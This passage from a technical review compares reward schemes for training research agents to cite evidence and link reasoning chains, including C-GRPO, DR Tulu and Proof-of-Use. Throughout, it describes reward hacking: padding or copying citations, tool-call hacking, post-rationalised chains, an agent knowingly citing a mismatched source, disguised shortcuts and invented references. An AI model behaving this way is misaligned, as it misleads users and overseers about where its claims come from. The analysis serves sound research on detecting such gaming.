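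This could supply the source label that parametric memory normally lacks, but the label shows that a document supports the claim, not that the model relied on it. If the training data contained thirty articles about the migraine drug, a single identifier would also leave out the other 29 and the press release they were based on.

### Rewards for a cited report

Research agents write long reports with many claims, so their rewards have to combine many judgements. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained the research agent of that name with a citation reward that has two parts:

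$$\text{citation reward} = 0.6 \times \text{average claim score} + 0.4 \times \text{share of cited snippets that exist}$$

A judge model scores each claim. Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. The claim's score is the F1 of the two. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one and 0 otherwise.

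Because of the second part of the formula, a report in which every claim cites a real but irrelevant snippet scores 0.4, while the same claims with a note that they have no sources score 0. A writer can also exploit the first part by adding obvious sentences that need no citation, which raises the average.

The citation reward supplements a rubric, which provides most of the training signal. The rubric is a list of criteria that a language model writes for each question after searching the web. During training, the same language model adds criteria by comparing several of the agent's reports, and software keeps the criteria that best distinguish good reports from bad. After this training, citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%.

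It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from the citation reward. When Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 to step 1,300, the average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. They had left it off in their main run because it slowed training, but turned it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. That wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that citations can get worse even when a report's overall score doesn't fall.

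DeepRubric, the method in *DEEPRUBRIC*, writes a rubric's criteria before the question. A language model builds an evidence tree up to three levels deep by dividing a broad topic into narrower questions and retrieving documents that help answer each one. It then works upwards from the narrowest questions to write one research question and its rubric. Only the factual criteria are backed by documents; the logical criteria concern comparison or reasoning. A second model checks the question and rubric, then keeps, revises or drops them.

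In the migraine case, the tree might branch into questions about the drug's effect, the length of the trials and the ages of the patients. A report that left out the ages would lose points even if everything in it were correct. This addresses the problem of omitted evidence, at least for evidence in the tree.

The rubric makes up 50% of the reward, format and citation quality 20% each, and searching 10%. After 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 9,000 such tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched DR Tulu. *DEEPRUBRIC* estimates that DR Tulu needed 13 times as many GPU-hours. But the model never has to show the tree in its report. The judge checks whether the report meets a criterion, and the model can meet it with a fact from memory or one from a document.

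### Rewarding the answer and the chain

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding a dependency chain, and it compares its approach directly with rewarding only the answer. The method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, uses artificial questions that a search agent can answer only by first identifying several people, places or organisations.

One such question begins with a charity that raises money for three health organisations, one of them a hospital in a city known for its stone buildings. The city's buses connect with an intercity depot, the depot gives access to a highway, and a scenic stretch of the highway became a separate road. The agent has to find out who took over that road in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, in Canada.

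Before training, a language model splits each question into statements with placeholders for the unknown names, such as "Oversight of E9 passed to E0 in the early 1970s". E0 is always the final answer. These statements are the rubric. After the agent responds, a judge model and some ordinary software check it in three steps:

1. The judge looks for the name of each unknown entity in the response. A statement can count only if the response names every entity in it.
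2. Software collects the text the agent saw on the pages it cites, up to 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement with the names filled in.
3. Software joins statements that mention the same entity. Starting from the answer, it follows these connections through the supported statements and discards any it can't reach.

The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three steps. The third step can disqualify many supported statements because of one failure. Suppose the charity question has ten statements, and the agent supports all of them except the eighth, which links the depot to the highway. The first seven then no longer connect to the answer. Only the last two, which concern the road, still count, so the reward drops to two out of ten.

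In the second step, the judge compares each statement with the text from all the cited pages at once, so an agent could shuffle its citations among its sentences and get the same reward.

### Two attempts with the same answer

The training algorithm is based on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent tries each question several times, eight in this case, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new version, C-GRPO, gives a correct answer

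$$0.7 + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{the attempt's rubric reward}}{\text{the highest rubric reward in the group}}$$

and still gives a wrong answer 0.

Zhang and colleagues show two real attempts at the charity question. An agent trained only on correct answers found the highway and the road but never identified the city, which is Kingston, Ontario. An agent trained with C-GRPO named and cited everything from the charity onwards. With the invented split into ten statements, and both attempts in one group, the rewards would be:

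| | Fully linked attempt | Guessed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Correct | Correct |
| Statements that pass all three steps | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reward for the answer alone | 1 | 1 |
| Reward in C-GRPO | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |

The effect of this gap depends on the other six attempts, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all six also guess the correct answer, the linked attempt scores 2.65 after this adjustment and each guess scores −0.38, so training discourages guessing. If only the answer were rewarded, all eight attempts would score the same and the agent would learn nothing from the question.

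On a harder question, the group might contain one linked attempt, three correct guesses and four wrong answers. The adjusted scores are 1.42 for the linked attempt, 0.84 for each guess and −0.98 for each wrong answer, so training still makes guessing more likely, though less so than linking. If no attempt in the group supports more than two statements, a guess that supports two gets the full reward of 1.00, because the formula compares it only with the group's best.

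### What the chain reward changed

Zhang and colleagues trained two agents, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 artificial questions. They tested them on four benchmarks of difficult web searches, with room for either 64,000 tokens, as in training, or 128,000. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Agent and token limit | Before reinforcement learning | Answer rewarded | Answer and chain rewarded |
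|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 64,000 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4 billion, 128,000 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30 billion, 64,000 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30 billion, 128,000 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

Rewarding only the answer helped at the length limit used in training but slightly hurt both agents when the limit was higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the agents learning shortcuts. During training, agents with the answer reward made fewer and fewer searches, apart from a brief rise, while agents with the chain reward eventually made more. The 30-billion-parameter agent also scored higher on a separate benchmark of open-ended research reports when trained with the chain reward, at 42.0 against 39.3 with the answer reward.

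From the scores alone, a reader might overestimate how much the chains improved. On a set of questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents answered correctly, the rubric had about ten statements per question. Before reinforcement learning, the agent supported and connected an average of 4.5 of them. Training reduced this to 4.0 when only the answer was rewarded and raised it to 5.2 when the chain was rewarded too. So even the best agent answered correctly while supporting and connecting only about half of the statements.

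Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method, using the smaller agent with the higher token limit:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| No check that the response names the entities | 34.3 |
| No check that statements connect to the answer | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The connection check accounts for more than half of the gain over the 28.7 scored with the answer reward. Without the check, agents learned to find entities that fit individual statements but were unconnected to the answer. Reducing the chain's share of the reward from 30% to 10% lowered the average to 30.8, and raising it to 50% lowered the average to 32.4.

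The last row shows why a wrong answer earns nothing. Early in training, correct answers are rare, so a well-cited wrong answer can score above the group's average and become more likely. *OpenReward* (2025) found a similar condition necessary when training a judge that searches for evidence, and rewarded searches only if the final judgement was correct. The judge searched too much without this condition, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded.

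Under this condition, an agent that traces nine links, finds that the tenth source has disappeared and honestly reports this gets the same zero as one that invents an answer. The condition also requires a question with a known answer, which disputed claims don't have.

### Checking whether the agent uses what it finds

C-GRPO rewards an agent when the pages it cites support its answer, so an agent that guesses the answer and then finds pages that agree can earn as much as one that worked it out from the pages. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward a search agent for relying on what it finds. They call it tool-call hacking when an agent earns rewards for correct searches and answers but its reasoning doesn't depend on the search results.

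In this method, the agent starts each step after a search by declaring whether the results were helpful and which items it will use. If it says yes, software sometimes replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic and measures how likely the agent would be to say yes again. The agent earns a reward of 0.7 if that likelihood falls from 90% to 20%. If it says no, software inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the agent earns a reward if it becomes more likely to say yes.

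The full reward averages the result of this test, a check that the cited items exist, and a score for the answer. Early in training, the answer's score depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct. On one benchmark of multi-step questions, the trained agent got 78.0% right, compared with 67.4% for a competing agent that had the same search tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for support, training often collapsed.

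However, the test only measures whether the agent's declaration depends on the search results. An agent could pass by recognising whether the text is on topic, then answer from memory. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, so the agent earns a reward for calling a false but relevant passage helpful. Abbas and colleagues' value substitution would be a more direct test because it checks the final answer.

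### How the methods compare

| Method | Links it rewards or trains | Where the labels come from | Support or reliance | Shared origins counted? | Answer still rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCite | Statement to sentences in the input | The model's own probabilities | Reliance | No | No |
| AttriCite | Passage to one paper | Authors' published citations | Neither directly | No | No |
| Source-aware training | Answer to one training document | Identifiers in the training data | Support | No | Trained, not rewarded |
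| DR Tulu | Each claim to its cited snippets | Judge model | Support | No | Yes, through the rubric |
| DeepRubric | Each claim to its cited sources | Evidence trees and judge model | Support | No | Yes, through the rubric |
| C-GRPO | Statements to cited pages and to the answer | Structure of the question, judge model and known answers | Support | No | Yes, 0.7 of a maximum of 1 |
| Proof-of-Use | Search steps to results, and answer to cited items | Edited search results, judge model and known answers | Both, in part | No | Yes, increasingly |

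Most of these methods don't trace information past the cited document. Even C-GRPO, which follows connections between several facts, doesn't check where a cited page got its information. Latent Quotient Evidence Training teaches a model to give less weight to documents that relay information from other sources, but the model outputs only a probability, not the chain of sources. Combining the two methods would require documents whose sources are known.

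### Earning the reward without the chain

Citing more text is the simplest way to raise a citation reward. Chuang and colleagues found that the best of ten citations tended to be slightly longer than the original. When they trained a model directly on pairs of best and original citations, it learned to favor longer ones. Its average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153, and citation F1 on one task fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

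They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citation in each pair, so that length no longer indicated which was better. F1 then rose to 71.5. But when they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the average citation grew to 195 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. Zhang and colleagues' limit of 20 cited pages also guards against excessive citation.

A model can also game this reward by copying sentences word for word from a source, which will support them even if they don't help answer the question. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of a reward hack that their changing rubric can penalise. But a penalty can also teach a model to disguise what it does, as happened with shortcuts in written reasoning in the Gemini 4 Argon experiment. A model could avoid a penalty for copying by changing a few words, without drawing on any more evidence.

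Search rewards are also easy to earn. DR Tulu's search reward counts the agent's searches, up to three, whether or not it uses the results. Ma and colleagues found that an agent trained without their method increasingly relied on a narrow set of search tools. They interpret this as tool-call hacking, but the evidence for that is only indirect, because an agent can use one tool repeatedly and still read the results carefully.

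One example used to showcase C-GRPO includes a weak link between a claim and its evidence. The question concerns a spy who, among other things, accidentally blew their cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent wrote in its reasoning that its source describes a former acquaintance rather than a group of officers, then added "but we can cite that". Its response mentions the acquaintance, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch, but Zhang and colleagues label the question fully solved.

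The judge may miss such cases. In a check of ten responses, it agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 decisions about support, but those responses came from an agent that hadn't yet been trained against the judge. An agent trained against it may have learned which weak links it accepts. Similarly, choosing answers with an entailment model raised that model's scores more than it raised human ratings.

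### Are invented citations a learned trick?

A reward that counts citations without checking them would favour references that look like evidence but don't exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether the training that follows pretraining encourages models to make up such references. The study tested 12 open models, from four successive training stages in each of three model families, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

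Databases and a language model with web search checked the references. An answer failed if any of its citations was invented or didn't support the claim. These failure rates are estimates from a statistical model:

| | Plain question | Request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Models after pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The low rates in the first row don't show that those models are careful, since they often ignored the request. One included a citation in only 5% of its answers. Length doesn't explain the jump in the second row, because the further-trained models failed 28 percentage points more often when the prompt requested citations than when it requested a long answer and didn't mention sources. The number of citations probably explains part of the jump, since each additional citation is another chance to fail.

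Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It rated answers from the further-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations. A carelessly designed reward could therefore encourage fake references. The study doesn't show that the real training rewards did so, and Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven".

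Two results count against the reward explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure sources, but it didn't. Failure rates rose most steeply in the first stage after pretraining, when models imitate examples and receive no reward, and then levelled off. The models may instead have learned to give users what they ask for, even when they have no source.

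Letting a model be unsure seems to help. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of answers included a citation, compared with 68% for the plain question. A reward could have the same effect by giving credit for leaving out a citation when the model has no source. DR Tulu's formula doesn't give that credit for claims that need a citation.

Post-rationalised chains are harder to detect, because every page they cite exists and every statement has support. C-GRPO may encourage them, since an agent that has guessed the answer can get a higher reward by searching for pages that confirm it. Users can still check those pages. To find out whether the agent relied on them, researchers could run Abbas and colleagues' substitution test before and after C-GRPO training.
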